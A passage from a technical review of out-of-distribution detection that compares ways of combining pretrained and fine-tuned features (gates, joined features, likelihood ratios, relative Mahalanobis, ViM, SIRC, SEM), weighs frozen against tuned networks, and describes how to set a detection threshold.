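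The gate failed on photographs of rocks. With nearest neighbours on the ResNet-50, it reduced false alarms for other domains only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Some training images, such as the marble countertop, are so unlike the others that they raised the filter's threshold to about 1.78, compared with about 0.47 for colon tissue and 1.08 for food. Many images from other domains are less than 1.78 from the rock images, so they pass the filter.

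The generic features still rank the images well: used alone, they catch 95% of the foreign images with false alarms on 6.6% of the rocks. A filter limited to flagging 1% of rocks cannot catch that many. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile cut the rate from 52.5% to 27.9%, but catching 95% of the foreign images would mean moving it to roughly the 93rd. Before lowering it that far, developers should check the most distant training images and remove any that do not belong.

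With a threshold at the 99th percentile, the filter also flags about 1% of familiar images, however good the second stage is. At 10,000 familiar images a day, the filter alone produces about 100 false alarms. Raising the percentile to 99.9 would reduce them to about 10. Yang and colleagues find that a higher percentile works well for narrow domains but can badly weaken the filter when the training data contain outliers.

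The gate looks less promising for text. Chen and colleagues did not test a gate with a 1% filter, but we can roughly estimate its miss rates from their average AUROCs under the normal model. It would miss about 48% of texts from new sources and 48% of texts from new classes, compared with 33% and 42% for the mean of the two scores. RoBERTa's generic features separate new sources less well than DINOv2's separate new image domains, so fewer texts from new sources exceed a strict threshold.

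### Joining the features

A detector can also combine the two networks before it computes a score. Dong and colleagues place the generic and tuned vectors end to end, which turns two vectors of $d$ numbers into one of $2d$, and train a new classification head on the result for 20 epochs. The logit for class $c$ is then

$$f_c(x)=w_{c,\text{gen}}^\top z_{\text{gen}}+w_{c,\text{tuned}}^\top z_{\text{tuned}}+b_c .$$

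Any score based on logits can use this output, and nearest-neighbour distance can use the joined vector directly.

The gains are largest when labels are scarce. With full tuning on two images per ImageNet class, joining the features raised the average AUROC of six scores from 0.736 to 0.811, and with four images per class, from 0.807 to 0.860. It often improved the classifier as well. On photographs of food, with two images per class, accuracy rose from 27% to 41%.

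These comparisons use the fully tuned network as the baseline, but detectors that use only the generic features are a harder test. The table gives AUROCs with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and SUN, a collection of scene photographs, as the OOD data. For the energy score, "generic" means a head trained on frozen features.

| Training images per class | Energy: tuned, joined, generic | Nearest neighbour: tuned, joined, generic |
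|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.643, 0.733, 0.860 | 0.711, 0.773, 0.813 |
| 4 | 0.738, 0.821, 0.885 | 0.781, 0.811, 0.842 |
| 8 | 0.814, 0.836, 0.898 | 0.820, 0.823, 0.827 |
| 16 | 0.832, 0.882, 0.905 | 0.846, 0.836, 0.827 |
| All | 0.897, 0.908, 0.906 | 0.881, 0.880, 0.805 |

With the energy score, joining the features always improves on the tuned network, but the generic features alone do better unless all the training data are used. With nearest neighbours, the joined features always score between the generic and tuned features. Joining works better with adapters. With all the training data, it raised the energy score's AUROC on this pair from 0.898 to 0.922, higher than any figure in the table.

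Nearest-neighbour distance gives this middling result because joining vectors simply adds their squared distances:

$$\lVert(a,b)-(a',b')\rVert^2=\lVert a-a'\rVert^2+\lVert b-b'\rVert^2 .$$

The feature set whose distances vary more therefore dominates the joined distance. Suppose the squared distances of familiar texts have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 on the generic features, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on the tuned features. A text from a new class has squared distances of 41 and 9. It is 5 standard deviations above the mean on the tuned features, but its joined squared distance is 50, which is only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean of 44 because the joined standard deviation is about 10. Scaling each vector to length one reduces the imbalance but doesn't make the two distances vary equally.

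### Why joining hurt detection on text

Chen and colleagues tried both joining and averaging the feature vectors from RoBERTa. They report that this raised FPR95 on new classes by more than 20 points and improved results only slightly elsewhere, presumably on new sources. They conclude that combining scores is better than combining features.

The disagreement with Dong and colleagues probably comes more from the tests than from the difference between images and text. The scene photographs differ from ImageNet in both class and source, so generic features detect them well. The 20-point loss is on new classes from the same source, where generic features are weak and mostly add noise to a good score from the tuned model. Dong and colleagues also report their largest gains when the network was tuned on only a few labelled images, whereas Chen and colleagues used thousands of training texts for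 SST-2 alone.

A trained head can also learn small weights for features that do not help to separate the classes, while a plain distance counts all features. Chen and colleagues do not name the detector they used with the joined features, but the rest of their method relies on distances. The Mahalanobis distance would remove the difference in scale, but it requires estimating a covariance matrix for 1,536 features instead of 768. That takes at least twice as many training texts and makes the estimate noisier.

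The head's advantage may not extend to new sources, since training on labels does little to encourage the use of features that reveal the source. Researchers could measure how much each of these differences matters by testing a trained head on joined text features, with held-out classes and new sources as separate pairs.

### The likelihood ratio

Language models offer a way to combine generic and tuned information without feature vectors. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, start with a pretrained language model and train a copy further on the ID texts, without their labels. For a text $x$, they divide the base model's likelihood by the tuned model's:

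$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)} .$$

A high value means that tuning barely raised the text's probability, or lowered it, so the text looks novel.

The idea comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If we knew every text's true probability under the OOD and ID distributions, flagging texts with a high ratio of OOD to ID probability would miss the fewest OOD texts at any given false-alarm rate. The OOD distribution isn't known in advance, so Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a stand-in, because OOD inputs are usually still ordinary human language and the base model was trained on a very broad sample of it.

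Their first tests use newsgroup posts as the ID data and Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. With the short film reviews of SST-2 as the OOD data, the likelihood from Llama-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.008, which means it was almost always higher for a film review than for a newsgroup post. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.063 against RTE and 0.755 against IMDB. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 against all three datasets.

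Text length causes this, as it did when Arora and colleagues scored film reviews by total log-probability. If a film review has 19 tokens with a typical probability of 1/50 each, its log-likelihood is about −74. A newsgroup post with 289 tokens at 1/20 each has a log-likelihood of about −866, so it is far less probable as a whole even though its words are more predictable.

Perplexity avoids this problem, so the jump from 0.008 to 1.000 overstates what the ratio adds to a well-built likelihood score. The newsgroup pairs are also easy, since RoBERTa's generic features were already near perfect on them.

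### Why the generic score is subtracted

Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns it into a difference between two novelty scores:

$$\log S(x)=\big(-\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)\big)-\big(-\log p_{\text{base}}(x)\big).$$

GNOME adds a generic score to a tuned one, whereas the likelihood ratio subtracts one, because the two generic scores measure different things. GNOME's generic score is the distance from an input to the task's own training texts, so a high value is evidence that the input is novel for the task. The likelihood ratio's generic score comes from a base model that has not been fitted to those texts. It measures how improbable the text is in general, because of its length, rare names or awkward phrasing. These properties also raise the tuned model's score, even for familiar texts, and subtracting the base model's score removes their effect.

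The table shows this with invented negative log-likelihoods for a detector trained on newsgroup posts:

| Text | Base model | Tuned model | Sum | Tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long newsgroup post, ID | 930 | 866 | 1,796 | −64 |
| Short newsgroup post, ID | 64 | 60 | 124 | −4 |
| Film review, OOD | 74 | 78 | 152 | +4 |
| Garbled advertisement, OOD | 420 | 400 | 820 | −20 |

The sum ranks the long familiar post as the most novel. The difference correctly ranks the film review first, but it scores the advertisement as more familiar than the short post. Both models assign low probability to the advertisement's misspelled words, so subtraction removes the evidence that the advertisement is out of distribution.

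Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in spam detection, where they tuned the model only on legitimate messages. On a set of text messages, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.960 and the ratio 0.866. They explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to evade filters, so their messages are not ordinary language and the base model approximates them poorly. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, with 0.991 compared with 0.721 for the likelihood. When spam examples were available, replacing the base model with a copy tuned on spam raised the ratio's AUROC on the text messages to 1.000.

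Length can still affect the ratio. In the table, the long post scores −64 and the short one −4 because each familiar token lowers the score a little. A long unfamiliar text that tuning makes slightly more probable could therefore score as more familiar than a short familiar one. Dividing the difference by the number of tokens is a simple variant to test when lengths vary widely.

### New classes and question answering

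Requests to dialogue assistants are a stricter test because the familiar and unfamiliar ones come from the same source and have similar lengths. The table compares the likelihood and likelihood ratio from Llama-7B with the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, which uses the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier tuned with labels. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Dataset | Likelihood, no labels | Ratio, no labels | Mahalanobis, with labels |
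|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960, 16.8% | 0.994, 2.3% | 0.998, 0.8% |
| SNIPS, two of seven intents held out | 0.912, 39.1% | 0.993, 2.9% | 0.978, 12.0% |
| CLINC, 150 familiar intents | 0.821, 53.8% | 0.917, 38.4% | 0.982, 9.2% |

The likelihood ratio beats the likelihood alone on all three datasets. It also beats the detector that uses labels on SNIPS, but falls far behind it on CLINC. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more on CLINC because they distinguish 150 intents. A larger model, Llama-13B, did not help, with an AUROC of 0.915 on CLINC. Size may still matter among smaller models, since in earlier work by other researchers the ratio computed with the much smaller GPT-2 did worse than a contrastive method.

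For question answering, short questions often contain too little information to classify. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the tuned model write an answer $a$ to the question $q$ and compute four ratios, using the question, the answer, the two together, and the answer given the question. The last is

$$S_{a\mid q}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid q)} .$$

They expect a specialised model to answer strangely when a question is outside its field. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned on mathematics problems, calculated a percentage of states. The table gives AUROCs for MetaMath and for a version of Llama 2 tuned on legal texts. The unfamiliar questions come from SQuAD (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

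| Familiar and unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer | Both together | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics, PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Law, SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Law, BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Law, PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |

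Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer alone, the only version above 0.5 in every row. Scoring the answer given the question does better in all three mathematics rows but very poorly on legal questions, so choosing between the two requires testing them on the model being used. Even the better version for mathematics does poorly against SQuAD, with an FPR95 of 79%.

Many of the AUROCs are far below 0.5, which means that the ratio consistently ranks familiar questions as more novel than unfamiliar ones. Uninformative questions don't explain this, because they would produce AUROCs near 0.5. Differences in length or format between the datasets could be the cause, so developers should check the direction of the score on known examples before using it.

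Computing the ratio takes two passes through a large model but, as with adapters, often requires storing only one model. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Combinations within one tuned network

Several scores apply the same arithmetic inside a single tuned network, which avoids the second pass. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the one-mean distance from the ordinary class-based one:

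$$s_{\text{rel}}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)-(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{all}}^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

In the two-dimensional example from the background section, the input at (3, 3) was unusual in a direction that does not separate positive from negative reviews. Its two distances are 16 and 16.7, and subtracting the second from the first gives a relative distance of −0.7. The input at (0, 1), halfway between the classes, has distances of 2.25 and 0, so its relative distance is 2.25. The first distance ranks (3, 3) as more unusual, but the relative distance ranks (0, 1) as more unusual, because the subtraction cancels deviations in directions shared by all classes. Relative distance should therefore be better for detecting inputs from new classes but worse for detecting inputs from new sources.

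ViM adds a feature score and a logit score instead of subtracting one from the other. It measures the length $r$ of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features, multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$ to match the scale of the logits, and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. The novelty score is the softmax probability of that class, which ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha r+s_{\text{energy}}$, where the energy score uses a temperature of 1. ViM can catch inputs that have confident logits but unusual features, unless tuning has suppressed the directions in which those features are unusual.

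SIRC is for developers who also want to flag the classifier's errors. It multiplies the softmax score by a factor that depends on a second novelty score $t$:

$$s_{\text{SIRC}}(x)=s_{\text{MSP}}(x)\,\Big(1+e^{(t(x)-\mu_t-3\sigma_t)/\sigma_t}\Big).$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $t$ on ID data. For an input with an average $t$, the factor is 1.05, so the softmax ranking barely changes. At 3 standard deviations above the mean the factor is 2, and at 6 it is about 21. The second score therefore matters mainly for clearly unusual inputs, and the softmax score still ranks likely errors among the others.

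### Cancelling style

The SEM score subtracts style so that the detector can tolerate familiar classes in new styles. Yang and colleagues introduce it in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They make the same independence assumption as Arora and colleagues, $p(x)=p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, with $x_s$ for the semantic part and $x_n$ for the style. The semantic part then follows by division:

$$\log p(x_s)=\log p(x)-\log p(x_n).$$

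SEM uses one mixture of Gaussians to estimate $p(x)$ from the network's last features and another to estimate $p(x_n)$ from the first-layer style statistics described earlier. Its novelty score is the overall novelty minus the novelty of the style. Unlike the base model in the likelihood ratio, SEM's style model is fitted to the task's training data. SEM therefore discounts an unfamiliar style, while the likelihood ratio can still flag inputs from a new source.

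On the test that counts restyled digits as familiar and letters as OOD, SEM had an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.325 for the maximum softmax probability. On the chest X-ray test, it separated CT scans from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.113.

With the style subtracted, the average AUROC of the Gaussian mixture on the last features rose from 0.873 to 0.885 across the two OOD sets closest to the digits. Against textures and everyday photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.697. Subtraction accounts for only part of this improvement, because Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to make its style statistics more distinctive.

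SEM does badly when style is the best evidence that an input is out-of-distribution. When only the original digits counted as familiar, its FPR95 on textures and photographs was 53.0%, compared with 0.4% for the energy score. SEM subtracts the style score, which would have been enough by itself, with an FPR95 of 0.0%.

### When to use which

| Situation | Combination | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of shift matter, and neither score separates its own kind almost perfectly | Average of standardised scores | Dilutes a signal that appears in only one score |
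| Generic features detect foreign inputs almost perfectly, and new classes also matter | Gate | Training outliers raise the threshold; the filter adds its own false alarms |
| A tuned image classifier uses adapters or has few labels, and training a new head is easy | Joined features with a trained head | Generic features alone may do better; a plain distance can lose the tuned signal |
| The inputs are ordinary language without labels, and a base and tuned language model are available | Likelihood ratio | Misses text that is strange to both models |
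| New classes matter more than new sources, and only one pass is affordable | Relative Mahalanobis distance | Cancels evidence of a new source |
| A single classifier has both informative logits and informative features | ViM | Tuning may have suppressed the unusual directions |
| The detector should catch the classifier's errors as well as new classes | SIRC | Barely reacts to moderately unusual features |
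| The detector should flag new classes but accept familiar ones in new styles | SEM | Misses inputs that style alone would reveal |

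## Deciding whether a stronger pretrained model is enough

Averages, gates and joined features all need a tuned network as well as a pretrained one, mainly because generic features tend to miss new classes. If a better pretrained network could detect new classes, a single distance in its unchanged features would be enough. Two groups of researchers, one in 2021 and one in 2026, reached opposite conclusions about whether this is possible.

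### The 2021 case for fine-tuning

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied new classes that closely resemble the familiar ones. Their main test used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Both contain small everyday photographs, but the classes differ, so a pickup truck is familiar and a lorry is new. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and used the Mahalanobis distance, which gave an AUROC of 0.962, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier method. The AUROC was 0.985 with the datasets swapped. The researchers also did the swapped task by eye on 3,780 images and reached 0.959.

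Both pretraining and fine-tuning affected detection. A transformer pretrained without labels scored 0.888 after fine-tuning, while one pretrained with labels scored 0.931 with about the same classification accuracy. ImageNet-21K has labels for many everyday animals and vehicles, so part of that advantage may come from the model having already learned the supposedly new classes.

Fort and colleagues give few figures for the untuned network. In their clearest comparison, they use some labelled OOD examples to train a small classifier on top of either the generic or the tuned features. They made this comparison on the photographs and on bacterial DNA, where the ID data are ten known classes of bacteria and the OOD data are sixty classes discovered later. The table gives the AUROCs.

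| OOD examples per class | Photographs: generic, tuned | DNA: generic, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887, 0.987 | 0.750, 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.957, 0.995 | 0.790, 0.865 |
| 100 | 0.977, 0.997 | 0.822, 0.885 |

On photographs, the advantage of tuning falls from 0.10 to 0.02 as the number of labelled examples grows. The generic features evidently contain most of the information about the new classes, and labelled examples help to find it. On DNA, the advantage falls only from 0.07 to 0.06, even though the network was pretrained on DNA sequences from the same benchmark.

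### The 2026 case for frozen features

Barkley and colleagues tested whether newer networks still need tuning, using 59 pairings of network and task (51 for images and 8 for text). They left every network unchanged and used no class labels, even in the score. Their two detectors were the one-mean Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED, which is based on the density of the features around each input.

ReSCOPED uses a small diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from the training features. In doing so, it estimates $s(z)=\nabla_z\log p(z)$, the direction in which the density $p$ of the features rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The detector compares the steepness with the curvature:

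$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)},\qquad \kappa(z)=-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z s(z)\big).$$

For $d$ independent features with a standard normal distribution, $s(z)=-z$ and $\kappa=d$, so $T=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. Then $T$ is close to 1 for most familiar inputs. It is 2 for an input with twice the usual squared length and 0 for an input at the mean.

ReSCOPED records the values of $T$ on the training data and gives a high novelty score to any input whose value is rare in that data. It would therefore flag both of those inputs, whereas the one-mean distance rates the input at the mean as the most familiar. The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one GPU. Barkley and colleagues chose its noise level on one pair of datasets and used it for all the others.

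The table shows how AUROC changes with network size for DINOv3 image networks (small, base and large) and Qwen3 text networks (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes. SSB-hard and NINCO contain images from other classes, many of them similar to those 200.

| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis, by size | ReSCOPED, by size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.864, 0.923, 0.970 | 0.864, 0.919, 0.969 |
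| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.997, 0.990, 0.983 | 0.994, 0.968, 0.969 |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 0.714, 0.795, 0.865 | 0.617, 0.829, 0.855 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 0.700, 0.800, 0.908 | 0.612, 0.838, 0.910 |
| CLINC150, unknown requests | 0.856, 0.867, 0.903 | 0.856, 0.861, 0.900 |
| SST film reviews, other text datasets | 0.939, 0.934, 0.951 | 0.764, 0.876, 0.949 |

Larger networks detect new classes much better. On SSB-hard, the share of pairs that the Mahalanobis distance ranks wrongly falls from 29% to 14%. The average gap between the two detectors on the two ImageNet-200 tests also shrinks, from 0.093 to 0.005. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the pretrained network improves.

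Detection of house numbers gets slightly worse with the larger network. The Mahalanobis distance ranks 17 pairs in 1,000 wrongly, compared with 3 for the small network. That is still excellent, but larger networks do not improve detection of every kind of shift.

Newer networks do not always detect similar new classes better. Among base-size networks, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.895 with the original DINO, 0.952 with DINOv2 and 0.923 with DINOv3. For house numbers, it was 0.761, 0.829 and 0.990, in the same order. Moving from DINOv2 to DINOv3 at that size would make detection far better for unrelated images such as house numbers, but slightly worse for similar new classes.

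### The missing comparison

The results show that frozen networks have improved at detecting new classes. To show that tuning has become unnecessary, researchers would also have to tune the same networks and find no further gain.

For images, Barkley and colleagues compare their frozen networks with the tuned ones Fort and colleagues reported in 2021. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ReSCOPED on the large DINOv3 reached 0.943, and the tuned network reached 0.962. With CIFAR-10, the best frozen network reached 0.970, and the tuned one reached 0.985. Coming this close without labels is impressive, but the older tuned network still ranked fewer pairs wrongly (1.5% against 3.0% with CIFAR-10). A tuned DINOv3 might do even better.

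The comparison for text is weaker. Barkley and colleagues write that frozen language models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels, but the fine-tuned methods in their table are versions of BERT adapted without the task's class labels. Earlier results on the same dataset, shown in the last two rows below, fill part of this gap. Both rows come from the paper by Zhang and colleagues on likelihood ratios, and the last is for the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, which uses class labels.

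| Detector on CLINC150 | Uses intent labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, one-mean Mahalanobis | No | 0.791 |
| Adapted BERT, best version | No | 0.821 |
| Frozen Qwen3-4B, one-mean Mahalanobis | No | 0.903 |
| Tuned Llama-7B, likelihood ratio | No | 0.917 |
| Tuned classifier from 2021, Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.982 |

Frozen Qwen3-4B clearly beats both versions of BERT, but it ranks about 10% of pairs wrongly, compared with under 2% for the 2021 classifier trained with labels. On this task, labels helped more than several years of progress in pretraining. The table lacks the most important entry, a recent language model tuned on the 150 intent labels. Llama-7B comes closest, but it was tuned only on the text of the requests.

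Chen and colleagues compared each network with its own tuned copy. On new classes of text, tuning lowered FPR95 by 37 points for RoBERTa-base and by 49 for RoBERTa-large, which started from worse frozen features. They suggest that RoBERTa-base did better than BERT because its pretraining text was more diverse. For models of that generation, the variety of the data may have mattered more than size.

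These networks from 2019 show that a larger network does not necessarily have more useful frozen features, but we can't infer from them whether the same is true of Qwen3 or DINOv3.

The SST results also suggest that the benefit of a larger model depends on the detector and the task. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC rose only from 0.939 to 0.951 as Qwen3 grew, while frozen BERT reached 0.965. ReSCOPED improved a great deal, but mostly by making up for a lower starting score. The OOD texts come from other datasets, so they differ in source as well as subject, and BERT, an older network, already detected them well.

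### Everyday subjects and specialised ones

CIFAR and ImageNet contain animals, vehicles and household objects. A pretraining set of more than a billion images probably includes many examples of most such things, including those that a test counts as new. A network trained on it may therefore separate a lynx from an unfamiliar wild cat without tuning. Pretraining is less likely to have covered the differences between types of colon tissue, and the frozen DINOv2 features did poorly on held-out classes across Yang and colleagues' specialised image datasets. Barkley and colleagues did not test such datasets, so their results don't show whether size solves that problem.

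*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows that even everyday OOD subjects remain difficult to detect when only the class changes. Its 655 OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set. Annotators had given each image an ImageNet label, but a careful review found that it showed something outside the thousand classes. For example, a black-footed cat was labelled "lynx" and a concert tuba was labelled "French horn". Because the familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same collection, a detector has few differences in source or style to rely on.

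The study compared networks fine-tuned on ImageNet with frozen networks in which only a linear head was trained. The table compares DINOv3-7B, the largest frozen network, with EVA02-L, the fine-tuned network with the best overall results, which has about one twentieth as many parameters. Each cell gives the best FPR95 and then the best AUROC from 21 detectors, chosen separately for each metric.

| OOD images | Frozen DINOv3-7B | Fine-tuned EVA02-L |
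|---|---|---|
| Places, photographs of scenes | 17.8%, 0.957 | 25.3%, 0.946 |
| NINCO | 18.1%, 0.960 | 16.9%, 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | 51.4%, 0.855 | 33.1%, 0.927 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 38.4%, 0.900 | 18.8%, 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 64.4%, 0.810 | 65.0%, 0.842 |

The frozen network does better on scenes, and the tuned one, EVA02-L, does much better on SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD. This pattern fits the familiar trade-off, but the two networks also differ in their pretraining. EVA02-L trained on ImageNet-21K labels before its final tuning, and both of those OOD sets take their images from ImageNet-21K. Some of its lead may therefore come from having already seen labeled examples of the classes treated as new.

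On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the two networks' FPR95 differs by 0.6 points, which is well within the sampling error for 655 images. Each network accepts nearly two thirds of the OOD images as in-distribution. The tuned network has a somewhat better AUROC, but neither tuning nor a network twenty times larger comes close to solving the task.

Labelled pretraining on many classes did help. In seven matched pairs of networks, pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K alone lowered FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k by an average of 4.7 points. In networks that started from CLIP, extra training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points and raised ordinary accuracy by at most 0.6. A "stronger" model can be larger, trained on more varied data, or trained on more labels, and these may not have the same effect on detection.

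### Feature geometry and training recipe

The same experiments suggest that the choice of detector still matters for large networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried four class-based versions of the Mahalanobis distance. The relative version subtracts the one-mean distance, and the normalised version first scales every feature vector to length one. The table gives FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

| Mahalanobis distance | ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned EVA02-L | Frozen DINOv3-7B |
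|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Relative | 83.7% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Normalised | 82.3% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative and normalised | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The choice of distance score makes little difference for EVA02-L, but it changes the error by 29 points for DINOv3-7B, the largest network in the comparison. A developer who tried only the plain distance would conclude that the frozen DINOv3-7B was nearly useless for this task, while one who tried only the last version would rate it the best network available. The convergence that Barkley and colleagues found holds for their two detectors and their tests, but not for distance scores in general.

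The shape of the features probably explains much of this. Barkley and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, which found that the performance of the Mahalanobis distance depends strongly on the features' spectrum and intrinsic dimension. The spectrum describes how the features' variation is shared among directions, and the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions needed to describe that variation.

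The same shift can be harder to detect when a model has more features. Suppose the features are Gaussian and a new class shifts an input by 3 standard deviations in each of ten directions, which adds 90 to its squared distance. With 768 features, the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of about 39, and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs misses about 28% of the new class. With 4,096 features, as in DINOv3-7B, the standard deviation is about 91, and a threshold set the same way misses about 74%.

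In the larger network, the new class's shift would have to spread over more directions to keep the same detection rate. Subtracting the one-mean distance cancels much of the variation that all classes share, which may be why the relative version helps DINOv3-7B so much. However, the plain one-mean distance got better at detecting new classes as the smaller DINOv3 networks grew wider, so width isn't the whole explanation.

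Training choices can alter the features even when the size and architecture stay fixed. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. Among versions with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2%, more accurate ones tended to detect OOD images better (rank correlation 0.38). Above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

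Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as MixUp and CutMix, blend pairs of training images. Krumpl and colleagues find that these methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

The particular combination of recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34%. Detectors such as ReAct and SCALE, which adjust unusual activations, were at or near their best on the standard network and could do much worse on others. SCALE still had the best average rank, but GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, came second and was more consistent.

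A detector can be consistent across training recipes and still be unsuitable for some aims. GRAM's AUROC for separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones was 0.500, no better than chance, while the maximum softmax probability reached 0.848. For a network with a heavily modified training recipe, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, including nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis distance. A developer who wants to flag the classifier's errors would have to check that these detectors suit that aim before following the recommendation.

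All 56 networks are ResNet-50s, though a preliminary check on vision transformers gave similar main findings. A single tuned network is a poor baseline for comparing frozen and tuned features. A frozen network may appear to catch up only because the tuned network's training recipe happened to suit the detector badly.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The decisive experiment would take one family of recent networks in at least three sizes, such as DINOv3 or Qwen3, and tune a copy of each on the task's labels. It would also have to separate two uses of labels that existing comparisons mix. Labels can change the features through tuning, or they can merely supply class means for the score. Four detectors per network would keep these apart:

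| Features | One mean, no labels | Class means |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A | B |
| Tuned | C | D |

The difference between A and B measures the benefit of using labels in the score, and the difference between B and D measures the benefit of tuning. Researchers who compare a label-free frozen detector with a published tuned one are comparing A with D, so their result combines both effects.

The main test should hold out classes from the same source and repeat this with several random selections. Half of the tasks should involve everyday subjects and half specialised ones, such as tissue types or the intents of a company's own customers. Some held-out classes should come from private or recent data that pretraining could not have included. A second test should use dataset pairs that differ only in their source, to check whether larger frozen networks keep their advantage there.

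For each network, the researchers should use at least two tuning recipes and several scores, including nearest neighbours and the relative, normalised Mahalanobis distance. They should choose among these using validation classes that do not appear in the final test. The test sets must also be large enough to estimate FPR95 precisely. For a fixed threshold and $n$ OOD inputs, the standard error of FPR95 is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is about 2 percentage points for 655 inputs and 1 point for 2,500.

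A stronger pretrained model is enough if D's advantage over B shrinks towards zero as the networks grow, on specialised subjects as well as everyday ones. If both improve but the gap stays the same, scale helps but does not replace tuning. The advantage may also disappear for everyday subjects and persist for specialised ones. The 2021 results on photographs and DNA suggest this third outcome is the most likely, although they come from much older networks.

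Developers can run a small version of the study on their own task. They leave out a third of the classes, tune on the rest, and compare B with D on the classes left out. If the frozen network does at least as well as the tuned one on those classes and on texts or images from a new source, the tuned score adds little. If the classifier is a head on that frozen network, the detector also needs no second pass. For a two-class task, they would have to collect examples that fit neither class instead of leaving classes out.

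## Setting the threshold and checking the detector in use

A novelty score only ranks inputs, so developers need a threshold to act on it. The threshold determines how many familiar inputs the detector flags by mistake, and developers can control that number with ID data alone, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out. ID data is not enough to control the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, because that share depends on inputs that have not arrived yet.

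### Choosing the number

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the ID data into three parts. Use the first to tune the classifier and compute the class means and covariances, the second to choose settings and standardise the distances, and the third only to set the threshold.
2. Find out how many alarms the reviewers can check. If 10,000 texts arrive each day and the reviewers have time for 150 alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1% takes up about 100 of those checks and leaves 50 for real OOD texts.
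3. Score the third part and sort the scores. For a rate of 1% and 2,000 texts, the threshold is the 20th highest score.
4. Run the detector silently on live inputs for a while and compare the number of alarms with the plan.
5. Switch it on, and record both component scores for every input.

The third part has to be separate because a covariance matrix fits the texts it came from better than it fits new ones. If the features were Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distances of $N$ training texts with $d$ features would average about $d$, while new texts from the same source would average about

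$$d\cdot\frac{N}{N-d}.$$

With 768 features and the 6,920 training reviews of SST-2, the averages are 768 for the training reviews and 864 for new reviews from the same distribution. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training reviews would be about 829, and it would wrongly flag roughly three quarters of those new reviews.

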